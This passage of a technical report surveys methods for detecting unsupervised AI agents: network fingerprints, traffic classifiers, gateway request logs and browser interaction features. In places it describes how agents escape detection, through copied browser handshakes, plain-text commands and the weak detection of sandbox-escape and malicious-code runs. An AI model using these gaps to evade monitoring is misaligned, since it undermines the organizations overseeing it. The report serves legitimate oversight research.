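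So far the extension is widespread in browsers but concentrated on one company's servers. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million active deployments, 99.99% of them controlled by Cloudflare. About one in five Firefox clients used the extension to start a connection on a given day. Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work* adds that OpenSSL, the encryption library on most servers, gained support only in version 4.0. Python and Node.js normally use OpenSSL, so home-made agents will probably keep revealing server names for some time after browsers stop.

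### Fingerprints of the client hello

The client hello also contains clues about the software that sent it. The client must list the encryption options it supports, and TLS libraries differ in which options they list and in what order. JA3, which Salesforce engineers published in 2017, combines five fields into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the fields are the same. The fields are the TLS version, cipher suites (sets of encryption methods), extensions, supported elliptic curves, and the formats for points on those curves.

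In 2023 Chrome began to shuffle its extensions, so the same browser produced a different JA3 hash on almost every connection. JA4, which the company FoxIO released later that year, avoids this by sorting the cipher suites and extensions first. A JA4 fingerprint has three parts:

- A readable part gives the transport protocol, the TLS version, whether the hello names a server, how many cipher suites and extensions it lists, and the application protocol, such as HTTP/2.
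- A hash summarizes the sorted cipher suites.
- Another hash summarizes most of the sorted extensions, together with the signature algorithms.

These fingerprints identify a TLS library and its settings, which many programs share. Two Python scripts that use the same version of the same library will normally send the same options, even if one is an agent and the other downloads weather data. Neither method includes the server's name in the fingerprint. An agent and a behavioural twin that runs the same script therefore have the same fingerprint.

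Combining a fingerprint with a destination is more useful. If a connection to a model service has a browser's fingerprint, it probably comes from a chat page, and if it has Python's, it probably comes from a script. This would remove much ordinary chatbot use from a list of suspected agents, but the ticket workflow and the backup agent would both remain on it. A program can also copy a browser's hello to avoid standing out.

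### From packets to a label

The packets after the hello contain more information. The backup agent's loop, for example, would appear as a prompt, a short wait, a stream of small packets, a pause while the command runs, and then a somewhat larger prompt. An observer could record this pattern without decrypting anything.

To classify such traffic, researchers record the time *t*, direction *d* and size *s* of each packet. The resulting sequence is called a trace. AgentPrint, a system that Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divides each trace into 1,800 equal time windows. For each window *w* and each direction *d*, it calculates two features:

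- N(*d*, *w*), the number of packets sent in that direction during the window
- B(*d*, *w*), the sum of their sizes in bytes

With two features, two directions and 1,800 windows, each trace becomes a table of 7,200 numbers. A neural network trained on labeled traces learns how these numbers differ between classes. For a new trace, it assigns a probability to each class and returns the most probable one.

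Other systems use summary statistics. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) calculate 176 of them, covering packet sizes, timing, pauses and bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction). Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

Replies that arrive in small pieces are unusually revealing. Canale and Soulis cite an attack that reconstructed 27% of assistants' responses from the lengths of these pieces. Major providers have since begun to group the pieces and pad them to standard sizes, according to Zhang and colleagues, but longer patterns such as pauses and bursts remain visible.

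### Which agent or which model

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for particular purposes, such as drawing diagrams or searching scientific papers. An automated browser sent each GPT different prompts and recorded 7,311 traces. The researchers randomly split each GPT's traces into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

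Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AgentPrint's average F1 across the 50 GPTs was 0.866. It fell to 0.824 when AgentPrint used only the connection to ChatGPT and ignored other traffic, such as files that the browser loaded from other websites. Random guessing among 50 equally common classes would score about 0.02, so the traffic contains a lot of information about which GPT is in use. AgentPrint did worst on GPTs that mostly produce plain text, which it often confused with each other.

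Some of Zhang and colleagues' choices made identification easier. They left out GPTs without special capabilities, wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's main functions, and discarded text-only replies shorter than 500 characters. Other choices made it harder, for example giving identical prompts to similar GPTs. More importantly for an organization, the GPTs' tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the traces record a browser using a website rather than an agent running commands on a laptop.

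To identify the model behind a reply, Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten openly available models, 100 times per prompt, for 60,000 interactions. Their classifier reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over the classes. Guessing would reach 10%. In a more detailed analysis, they put all traces of a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was tested only on new prompts. Accuracy was still 95.7%, or 94.2% with burst features alone.

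Accuracy was much lower when conditions changed after training. Rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, reduced it to 75.0% in the worst case. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to 20 had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%.

The fingerprint seems to reflect the whole system that serves the model. The classifier could almost perfectly distinguish two of the models that had the same underlying network but different training. If this also holds for commercial services, a provider could change its fingerprint by updating a model or its servers, and an organization would need new training data after each such update.

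### Which task

Traffic also gives some indication of what a model or agent is doing. Zhang and colleagues sorted GPT conversations into five types of behaviour, such as image generation and calls to outside services. They report an F1 score of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix. Most errors involved conversations in which the GPT sent the user to another website.

Pouryousef and colleagues divided prompts sent directly to a model into six categories, including code generation, mathematics and summarization. In their detailed analysis, the classifier identified the category of new prompts with 67.4% accuracy, although their abstract gives an average of 76.7%. Code was the hardest category, with an F1 score of 55%, because the classifier often misclassified it as mathematics.

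That analysis excluded outgoing traffic because prompts in some categories were much longer than in others. The median encrypted request ranged from 78 to 1,388 bytes across categories, and a classifier using only request traffic reached 51.7% accuracy. A classifier can easily learn accidental differences in a data set, including in a study that compares agents with other software. If all the agents had long prompts, for instance, the classifier might learn only to recognize long prompts.

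The same study also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. The number of runs is given as 2,838 in the abstract but 3,970 in the description of the data. The classifier's accuracy was 90.7% at best, and 85% to 86% in the main tests on tasks that were not in the training data. Accuracy was lowest, at 52%, when the classifier was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams that communicated directly, or the reverse. It was 83% when the training and test teams coordinated in the same way.

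All these agents used the same small model on a server the researchers ran themselves, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside that machine. This setup isolates the effect of the task, but the traffic never crossed an ordinary network, where delays and other programs would have disturbed its timing.

The data closest to what an organization would see on its laptops come from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using five combinations of agent and model. The runs covered 20 tasks in five scenarios, including the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. The researchers split the runs at random within each task and tested existing traffic classification methods. The table compares the results with those of a rule that always chooses the most common class.

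| Question | Classes | Methods tested | Accuracy | Always choosing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the run malicious? | 2 | 13 | 0.904–0.981 | 0.904 |
| Which scenario is it? | 5 | 13 | 0.431–0.727 | About 0.33 |
| What type of action is it? | 47 | 8 | 0.355–0.462 | 0.25 |

The accuracy figures for detecting malicious runs look best but are the most misleading, because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign. A program that called every run benign would be as accurate as the weakest method, which found three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. A better method, originally designed to identify websites, found 17 and wrongly flagged two benign runs.

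Detection depended heavily on the kind of attack. Four methods found nearly all the attacks on a website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a restricted environment. Website attacks involve many distinctive connections, whereas the network traffic from the other runs looked much like that of normal programming.

The methods also confused scenarios that involve similar work. Across all 13 methods, 35% of runs that assessed scientific evidence were mislabeled as general question answering. The ten most common types of action made up 72% of the test data but more than 91% of each method's correct answers, so the methods mostly failed to recognize rare actions.

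Many actions leave little trace on the network, which makes agents harder to detect. When Claude Code searches the web, it delegates the search to the model service, so the laptop mostly exchanges data with that service. But when it fetches a particular page, the laptop contacts the website directly. When the backup agent deletes temporary files, the deletion produces no traffic.

Eight of the methods recognized scenarios better when Li and colleagues gave them only the traffic to and from the model, and average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. Destination matching separates this traffic from the rest, so it could be a useful first step.

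### Whether it is an agent at all

An organization searching for unknown agents doesn't know whether a piece of traffic comes from an agent, so it needs a classifier that has also been trained on traffic from other software. None of these studies included ordinary automation for comparison.

| Study | What the classifier identified | Ordinary automation included? | Programs absent from training? |
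|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT, type of behaviour | No | 166 other GPTs in one test |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Model, type of prompt, team task | No | No, only new prompts and tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Malicious or benign, scenario, type of action | No | No, the main split keeps no agent aside |

Most of the tests use a closed set, in which every test trace belongs to a class the classifier already knows. The reported accuracy is therefore the chance of a correct label *given that* the traffic comes from one of those classes, and it doesn't measure performance on other traffic. For example, the closed-set version of AgentPrint would have to label the traffic of `npm install` with the name of a GPT.

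Accuracy can fall sharply when most traffic comes from sources that aren't on the classifier's list. Suppose an organization records 1,000 traces, of which 20 come from listed agents. A classifier that is 98% accurate on those agents will label about 20 traces correctly. It will also label each of the other 980 as one of the listed agents, so its accuracy over all the traffic is about 2%.

Developers can reduce this problem by letting the classifier answer "unknown" when its highest probability is low. But they need examples of ordinary traffic to set the cut-off, and neural networks are sometimes very confident about data unlike anything in their training. Developers would still have to test the classifier on real non-agents to measure its false positive rate.

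Zhang and colleagues' "open-world" test partly addresses this. They added 428 traces from 166 GPTs outside the original 50, which AgentPrint had to recognize as unlisted. F1 fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. However, the added traces were still GPT conversations, so the test measured whether AgentPrint could tell listed GPTs from unlisted ones. These traces also made up 5.5% of the data, whereas in an office almost all traffic would come from outside the list.

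The average F1 may also hide poor performance on the unlisted GPTs. If they count as a 51st class, a score of zero on that class would lower the average only from 0.866 to 0.849. This calculation doesn't show that AgentPrint failed to recognize them.

All three studies also used cleaner traffic than an office network provides. Li and colleagues ran each task in its own virtual network, while the other two assumed that the observer could separate one interaction from the next. On a working laptop, an agent's packets mix with those from email, video calls and software updates.

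A more relevant experiment would start with connections to model services and compare agents with chatbots, ticket workflows and scripts that only request summaries. It would also test the classifier on programs that were entirely absent from the training data. This matters most for agents that aren't part of a product, because each employee's script may be new to the classifier. The classifier might well work, since agents probably have a recognizable pattern of requests and pauses, but the existing results don't establish how often it would be wrong.

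Even an accurate classifier would raise a privacy problem. Zhang and colleagues present AgentPrint as an attack, and show that knowing which GPTs people use can reveal their occupation. For 49 real participants, the system's top three guesses included the correct occupational group 69% of the time. An employer that used similar methods to find agents could learn much more about its staff than which software they run. An employer willing to accept that degree of intrusion may get better evidence by reading the requests themselves at a gateway.

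## Patterns in requests to language models

A gateway gives its operator much better evidence than packet sizes and timing. Programs encrypt their requests only as far as the gateway, so its operator can read the same text as the provider that runs the model.

Neither a company's gateway nor a model provider receives all of the company's requests to language models. The gateway misses requests that an employee sends straight to a provider with a personal access key, and requests to a model running on the employee's laptop. A provider receives only the requests for its own models.

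### A log of four requests

Suppose the disk fills up again and the employee starts the backup script. This time the model uses a single command to delete the old files and restart the backup. The gateway records four requests, all with the same access key and the same definition of one tool, a shell. Prompt length is in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Request | Time | Messages | Tokens | New since the last request | Content of the reply |
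|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | 2 | 900 | Standing instructions and the employee's request | A command to print the backup log |
| 2 | 09:00:06 | 4 | 1,500 | That command and the log | A command to list the largest files |
| 3 | 09:00:13 | 6 | 1,900 | That command and the list | A command to delete old files and restart the backup |
| 4 | 09:02:00 | 8 | 2,100 | That command and its output | A message that the backup has finished |

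Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, give a formula for how each prompt extends the previous one, which in simplified form is:

H(*i* + 1) = H(*i*) ‖ r(*i*) ‖ o(*i*)

After the first request, each request an agent sends to a language model contains the previous history, followed by the model's reply and the output of the tools. A conversation with a chatbot grows in the same way, except that the person's next message takes the place of the tool output. Agents and chatbots therefore differ in where the text after each reply comes from.

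The fields in the log answer different questions.

| Field | Uses a model? | Acts through tools? | Chooses its steps without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Tool definitions | Yes | Shows what the program offers to do | No evidence |
| Tool calls in replies | Yes | Shows that the model asked for an action | The model chose the step, but a person may still have to approve it |
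| Returned results | Yes | Good evidence that the action took place | The next step may depend on the result |
| Message history | Yes | Shows how many actions came before | Shows whether a person or a tool supplied the latest message |
| Access key | Yes | No evidence | No evidence, but it helps to group requests |
| Timing | Yes | No evidence | A weak hint |

Of the other programs from the first section, the automation script would leave no request logs. The chatbot's logs would show a growing history but no tool calls. The ticket workflow would send one request, receive one tool call and never return a result. A reasonable rule would therefore flag a program when it returns a tool result and the model then responds with another tool call. This rule fits Canale and Soulis's definition of an agent quite closely.

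But the developer's assistant could produce exactly the same log as the backup agent, because the log normally doesn't record a click on "allow". The gap of nearly two minutes before request 4 doesn't show which one made the requests, because the backup might have been running for that time or the developer might have been away from the desk.

### Traffic from known agents

Most studies of request logs aim to make models cheaper to run. Before a model answers, it computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the provider can reuse the stored values. The share of input tokens whose values can be reused measures how much requests repeat one another.

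*SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) analysed requests to two large clusters of Alibaba's Bailian model service during two peak hours on May 29, 2026. Both clusters served only a paid coding-agent product. With unlimited storage, the service could have reused more than 80% of the input, compared with 54–62% in earlier chat workloads. About two thirds of the reuse came from earlier requests in the same session, and another 18–20% from the standing instructions that an agent product sends at the start of every session.

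Reuse was also fast, with about 90% of it coming within roughly 100 seconds of the previous request that shared the content. The traces label each request by what triggered it: a user, the agent, or compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history so that the session can continue with a shorter one. Reuse was fast because the agent triggered most requests, and an agent sends its next request as soon as it has the tool's output.

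Three other studies from 2026 found similar patterns among known agents:

- Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 761 million model calls by GitHub Copilot's coding agent during one week in June. The agent initiated 87% of them, and there was about one tool call for each model call. The telemetry contained no prompt text, so an organization can measure these patterns without reading what its employees write.
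- Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. An average session had 73.6 model calls that followed a tool result and 8.9 that followed a user's message, so about 89% of calls continued the loop.
- Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million requests on an Ant Group platform for general-purpose agents. In the median request, the service reused 98.1% of the input.

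The trigger labels mean different things in the Alibaba and Ant Group data. In the Alibaba traces, "agent" means that the agent sent a particular request automatically. In the Ant Group data, an agent-triggered task is one that started automatically, such as a recurring job. These tasks made up 35.8% of the total, but they were mostly shorter than user-triggered tasks, with a 90th percentile of five requests compared with 12. Who started a task is poor evidence about autonomy, because a person can start one and then leave the agent to take every step alone.

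Even labels for single requests can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues call a step user-initiated if its first new input is a message from the user. If the user sends a message while the agent is working, the harness delivers it with the next tool result, and the step counts as tool-initiated.

### Why reuse alone is not enough

Providers already measure reuse rates, but a high rate doesn't identify an agent, because it mostly reflects how long a conversation continues and how much each step adds. In the four-request log, requests 2, 3 and 4 repeat 4,300 of the 6,400 tokens sent in total, or 67%. If the run had 20 requests and each added 400 tokens, the share would be 91%. A person who exchanged 20 messages of that length with a chatbot would produce the same share.

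*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of program by the same method, and the results for those kinds overlap heavily. The figures again assume unlimited storage.

| Workload | Input the service could reuse |
|---|---|
| Coding agent on software problems | 98% |
| Ordinary chat | 74% |
| Questions answered from retrieved documents | 71% |
| Research agent with parallel branches | 20% |

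A threshold of 70% would flag ordinary chat and the document service but miss the research agent. That agent averaged 39.5 model calls per task but spread them over about 33 separate histories. Most of these were only one or two calls long, so there was little to repeat.

The source of the reuse is more informative than the amount. In the document service, all reuse came from other sessions, because many questions drew on the same documents. In ordinary chat, most came from the same session, as it does with a coding agent. A detector that separates reuse within a session from reuse across sessions can rule out many single-request services, but to distinguish chat from agents it still has to check whether a person or a tool supplied the latest message.

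Cache records can also understate how much text successive requests share. In the Copilot data, the service reused 90% of the input on average while the agent worked on one user request, 55% when the user sent the next one, and 8% after a switch to another model. The new model can't use the old model's stored values, even if the text of the history is unchanged. A gateway that compares the text of successive requests would still find the match.

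### Rebuilding sessions

The rule about returned results depends on knowing which requests belong together. This is obvious in a short log with one access key, but not at a large service, because the usual interfaces for calling models don't require a session identifier. Many of Alibaba's business customers also send their requests through shared proxies, which hide which computer each request came from.

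Wang and colleagues therefore reconstructed the sessions afterwards. Their traces contain no prompt text, only a hash for each block of 512 tokens. They treated request *y* as the continuation of an earlier request *x* if it met three conditions:

1. *x* and *y* have the same user ID.
2. The turn number of *y*, which is its position in the conversation, is one higher than that of *x*.
3. The sequence of hashes for *y* begins with the whole sequence for *x*.

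The four requests in the backup log would have the hash sequences A, AB, ABC and ABCD, counting only full blocks. Each later sequence begins with the one before it, so the method would link all four requests into one session without revealing that the employee's backup had failed.

The method can link requests from different runs, because a user ID may stand for a whole organization. If two employees start the backup script at about the same time, both first requests have the sequence A, because the first block holds the same standing instructions. The method could then link either run's second request to either first request. This would assign some actions to the wrong run, but it wouldn't hide the loop.

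Compaction causes a different error, because the new prompt no longer begins with the old one. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. In the Copilot data, only 7.8% of sessions had one, but these accounted for 44% of all tokens, so the longest and probably most interesting sessions are the most likely to be split into pieces.

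Requests are easier to link between compactions. The prompt grew in more than 99% of steps that followed a tool result, in both Claude Code and Codex. In Codex, it shrank in 31% of steps that followed a user's message. A prompt can grow even when its beginning has changed, but these figures suggest that links hold well while an agent works alone and break more often when the user returns.

Nobody has measured how accurate the Alibaba reconstruction was, because there were no true identifiers to compare it with. The reconstructed sessions averaged 2.3 turns, whereas Copilot sessions averaged about 41 model calls. Some of this difference may be real, but the two-hour window, compaction and branches handed to other agents could also have split longer sessions.

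Sessions were also short on the Ant Group platform, where the median session had two requests, so at most one tool result could come between them. A detector that waits for several rounds of the loop would raise fewer false alarms but miss many brief runs.

An organization that controls its gateway can avoid much of this guesswork. Yuan and colleagues launched each agent through a small program that gave it a unique access key, so their gateway could group every request from one run. This works only for agents launched through such a program, but a company could also issue separate keys to each program and user, then apply the hash method within each key.

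### Anthropic's million tool calls

By contrast, Anthropic's study of autonomy analyzed individual tool calls instead of sessions on its public API, through which customers' programs call its models. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and asked Claude to classify each one using the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point.

Claude scored each call's autonomy from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent appeared to operate independently rather than follow explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, which came to 3.2 for retrieving patients' records for a user, 7.7 for automated cryptocurrency trades, and 8.0 for routine checks on the health of computer systems. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for ranking activities than for deciding whether one program is autonomous.

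A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, with shares of 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, but was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved. A prompt may contain a person's words even though nobody is steering the agent, for instance when a program moderates messages from users.

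This kind of error is fairly useful in a detector of unsupervised action. An alert would usually be correct (high precision), but some unsupervised calls would go unnoticed (lower recall). The error also suggests that at least 27% of the calls had no human involved. That is a share of tool calls, not of agents, and an agent that makes more calls is more likely to appear in the sample. The data end in early 2026, and the share may well have changed since.

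Anthropic's statement that it can't reliably link API requests into sessions is compatible with the Alibaba work, because the two companies faced different problems. Alibaba's clusters served one coding product, and its agents mostly extended their histories in a regular way. Anthropic's API serves thousands of customers, who can shorten, reorder or rewrite a history, or divide one task among several histories. A method that works on traffic like Alibaba's may therefore fail on much of Anthropic's.

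The companies also needed different levels of accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the sessions to study how to distribute work among servers, and a few wrong links do little harm for that purpose. A claim that a particular customer's agent acted alone for an hour would need much better evidence.

Anthropic does not have this difficulty with its own product, Claude Code, because it can link the product's requests. In a later study, it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. A company's gateway falls between these cases. It handles many unfamiliar programs, but far fewer than a public service does, and the company can decide who gets which key.

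### Programs that would mislead a detector

A chatbot with a search tool is the most common borderline case. The model asks for a search, receives the results, and may then search again, so the log contains a loop. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a search-based question-answering service with 141,376 sessions and 373,678 searches in one day, or about 2.6 searches per session. Such a service is an agent, though usually a harmless one, if the definition counts consulting an outside source as acting through a tool. An organization can use the tool definitions to give a program with a shell more attention than one that can only search.

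Fixed document pipelines are easier to rule out as agents. In one system that Chang and colleagues tested, the program always retrieved documents and then called the model. In a variant, a model first decided whether retrieval was necessary, and the system skipped it for 90% of questions. The variant lets a model choose a step but has no loop. A detector that treats any choice by a model as a sign of an agent would flag it, while one that looks for returned tool results followed by further actions would not.

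Batch jobs resemble agents mainly in the speed and repetition of their requests. Suppose a script sends 10,000 customer reviews to a model overnight, each with the same long instructions. The requests arrive quickly, no person is present, and the provider can reuse most of each prompt. In the single-request business traffic that Chen and colleagues studied, 0.2% of the distinct blocks supplied 80% of the reuse. A rule based on speed and repetition would wrongly flag the script as an agent. Checking the message history would prevent this error, because every request starts a new conversation and none sends the result of an earlier action back to the model.

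Agents that issue commands in plain text, as *mini-swe-agent* can, cause the opposite error. The log may then contain no tool definitions or structured tool calls, and the harness can return the command's output as if a user had typed it. A detector that reads only the structured fields would classify the program as a chatbot. A study that samples tool calls, as Anthropic's did, could also miss it. To find it, the gateway has to search the text for a command in one reply and matching output in the next request, which is more intrusive than reading the structured fields and probably more prone to error.

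An agent can also divide its work among several models. Chang and colleagues tested a research agent that used one model to plan and others to write and summarize. If different providers ran those models, each would receive only part of the task. The planner's provider might see tool calls without results, and the summarizer's provider might see only unrelated documents. The company using the agent could join the parts at its own gateway if all of them passed through it under a common key.

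Harnesses also send requests of their own. In one day of production traffic from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions, Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions and 2,684 other auxiliary calls, including safety checks and tests for agents stuck in a loop. Seen alone, such a call looks like it came from a simple program that sends a model one request. An inventory that treated each unlinked request as a separate component would count these calls as extra programs.

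Human review is the hardest thing to establish. It is sometimes visible because the agent has a tool for asking the user a question. On the Ant Group platform, the median wait between such a question and the next request was 47 seconds, but only 0.4% of tool calls were of this kind. The harness may also tell the model when a developer refuses a proposed command, but an approval usually adds only the command's normal output to the history.

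Long waits between requests don't reliably show that a person was reviewing the agent's work. Most idle periods in the coding agent's sessions lasted between one and ten minutes, and their causes included approvals, slow subagents and users who hadn't yet given the next instruction. Review can also happen after the last request. If an agent prepared 50 payments overnight for a clerk to check in the morning, the log would show the same tool calls as if the bank had paid them immediately.

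For known products, the laptop may hold better evidence about approval than the gateway. Claude Code and Codex log each session by default, and Zhu and colleagues list the permission mode among the details these logs record. An organization could match the logs to the requests at its gateway. The backup script keeps no such log unless the employee who wrote it added one.

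## Browser fingerprints, typing and mouse movement

Some agents work in a web browser. Suppose an employee signs in to the company's expenses system and asks a browser agent to claim for last month's train tickets. The agent fills in and submits the form within the employee's session, so the expenses system records a normal claim from the employee's account and usual laptop. The agent's requests to its model often go straight to the maker's servers, so the company's gateway may have no record of them.

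Security teams may see only the employee's signed-in session, according to Menlo Security's *What Changes When AI Agents Become Enterprise Actors*. TechRadar's *Thousands of organizations have a new unexpected employee onboard* describes such an agent's actions as indistinguishable from legitimate behaviour, because the agent has the same privileges as the user. That is true of the account and its permissions, but a web page receives far more detail than an application log usually keeps. A script in the page can collect two kinds of evidence:

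- A **browser fingerprint** describes the software and the computer, for example the browser version, screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores.
- An **interaction fingerprint** describes how the visitor types, scrolls, moves the pointer and clicks. The browser reports each of these actions to the page as a timed event, such as a key going down or coming back up.

A company can add a script like this to its own applications. To run one on other companies' websites, it needs the site owner's cooperation or software inside the employee's browser.

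### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to test whether these fingerprints distinguish agents from people and from each other. They ran seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 runs, split across three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary.

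For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 samples. The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 interaction features for each sample. They trained a classifier made of many decision trees on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| Interaction only | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
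| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the classifier used only browser features, its errors were among Atlas, Browser Use and Claude. All three ran on the same MacBook, where they produced identical fingerprints. Atlas ran only on that machine, so most training examples with this fingerprint were labeled "Atlas", and the classifier gave that label to the other two as well.

No agent shared a browser fingerprint with a student, but this is weak evidence that fingerprints would differ in an office. The agents ran on three laboratory computers or in the cloud, while the students used their own machines. In the expenses example, the agent and the employee use the same browser on the same laptop, so their fingerprints could be identical. Wang and colleagues caution that such overlap may well occur in practice.

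Browser fingerprints are more useful when an agent uses its own browser or alters its settings. Skyvern reported a New York time zone on a computer where the other agents reported Los Angeles. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguished six agents from people and from each other using network, request and browser data, without interaction features. It also found that attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. However, its human baseline came from the researchers' own machines, so the study has a similar weakness.

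### How the agents typed and clicked

The interaction features were more revealing. The table shows the average time between keys and the average time each key stayed down.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Between keys | Key held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Inserting long text directly, then typing the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
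| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filling the field directly, or typing if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Atlas, Comet, ChatGPT Agent | Pasting | – | – |

ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. The students' timing also varied far more from key to key than any agent's did.

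Pointer movement was an equally strong clue. When a student moved the mouse to a button, the page received a continuous stream of positions along a curved path, whereas an agent's click produced only one position, exactly at the target, immediately before the click. Agents also scrolled in sudden jumps. In the combined classifier, the most important interaction feature was whether the visitor pasted anything, followed by the range of angles in the pointer's path.

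The classifier achieved these near-perfect scores on tasks it had seen in training. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for interaction features alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser features added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, probably in part because the agents still ran on the same computers. The researchers don't report how often the classifier's new errors involved confusing an agent with a person, which matters more to an employer than confusing Comet with Manus. They also don't say whether they kept all of each student's samples on the same side of the 80–20 split.

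Detection also takes time. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute of activity when both kinds of features were used together, and after about three minutes with interaction features alone. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a detector using only interaction features might not reach its best accuracy until after the agent had submitted the form.

The researchers then repeated the tasks with Cloudflare's free bot protection switched on. It fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent recognized all seven, but the comparison heavily favours it because its classifier was trained on these agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known AI crawlers and assistants. Cloudflare probably caught Manus because Manus identifies itself, and detection of this kind depends on the agent's cooperation. In July 2026, after this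 test, Cloudflare released Precursor, which examines behaviour. InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026) lists mouse movements and keyboard timing among Precursor's signals.

### Combining four layers

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined interaction data with evidence from the connection. Their system, MARK, records the timing of requests, the TLS settings in the client hello, the HTTP headers, and the visitor's interaction with the page. They ran six agents 30 times each on a set of seven test pages. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each.

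The table gives the F1 score for each class, using one layer at a time.

| Visitor | Timing | TLS | HTTP | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

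Once a visit was complete, interaction alone reached 100% accuracy, the same as all four layers together, so the other three added nothing measurable. Both results exclude the crawlers, which don't run the script that records interaction. The TLS and HTTP layers identified the crawlers almost perfectly.

Those two layers were mainly useful at the start of a visit, before the visitor had typed or clicked much. After three requests, the combined F1 score was just above 60%, which is well above chance for so many classes but too low to justify blocking an employee's session.

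Each layer also revealed something different. The order in which clients listed their encryption methods divided the agents into two groups, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the computers the agents ran on. The HTTP headers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified a "headless" browser, one that runs without a visible window, which distinguished them from people but not from each other. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent header combinations that a normal browser would not produce. In the expenses example, an agent inside the employee's own visible browser would presumably send that browser's ordinary headers, so much of this evidence would be missing.

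The perfect interaction score should also be discounted somewhat, because the 108 interaction features include which test pages the visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. A classifier could learn to look for that skipped page, which wouldn't help it detect agents on a real expenses form. All 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so the "human" class in the TLS and HTTP layers partly describes that computer. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might reveal the source machine, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

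Thirty people are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with no errors in 30 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to about 12%. A company with 5,000 employees would want a much tighter bound before acting on the results.

### The model or the automation tool

Most of these clues come from the software that operates the browser, so they don't show that a language model is choosing the actions. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, using 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common browser automation tool.

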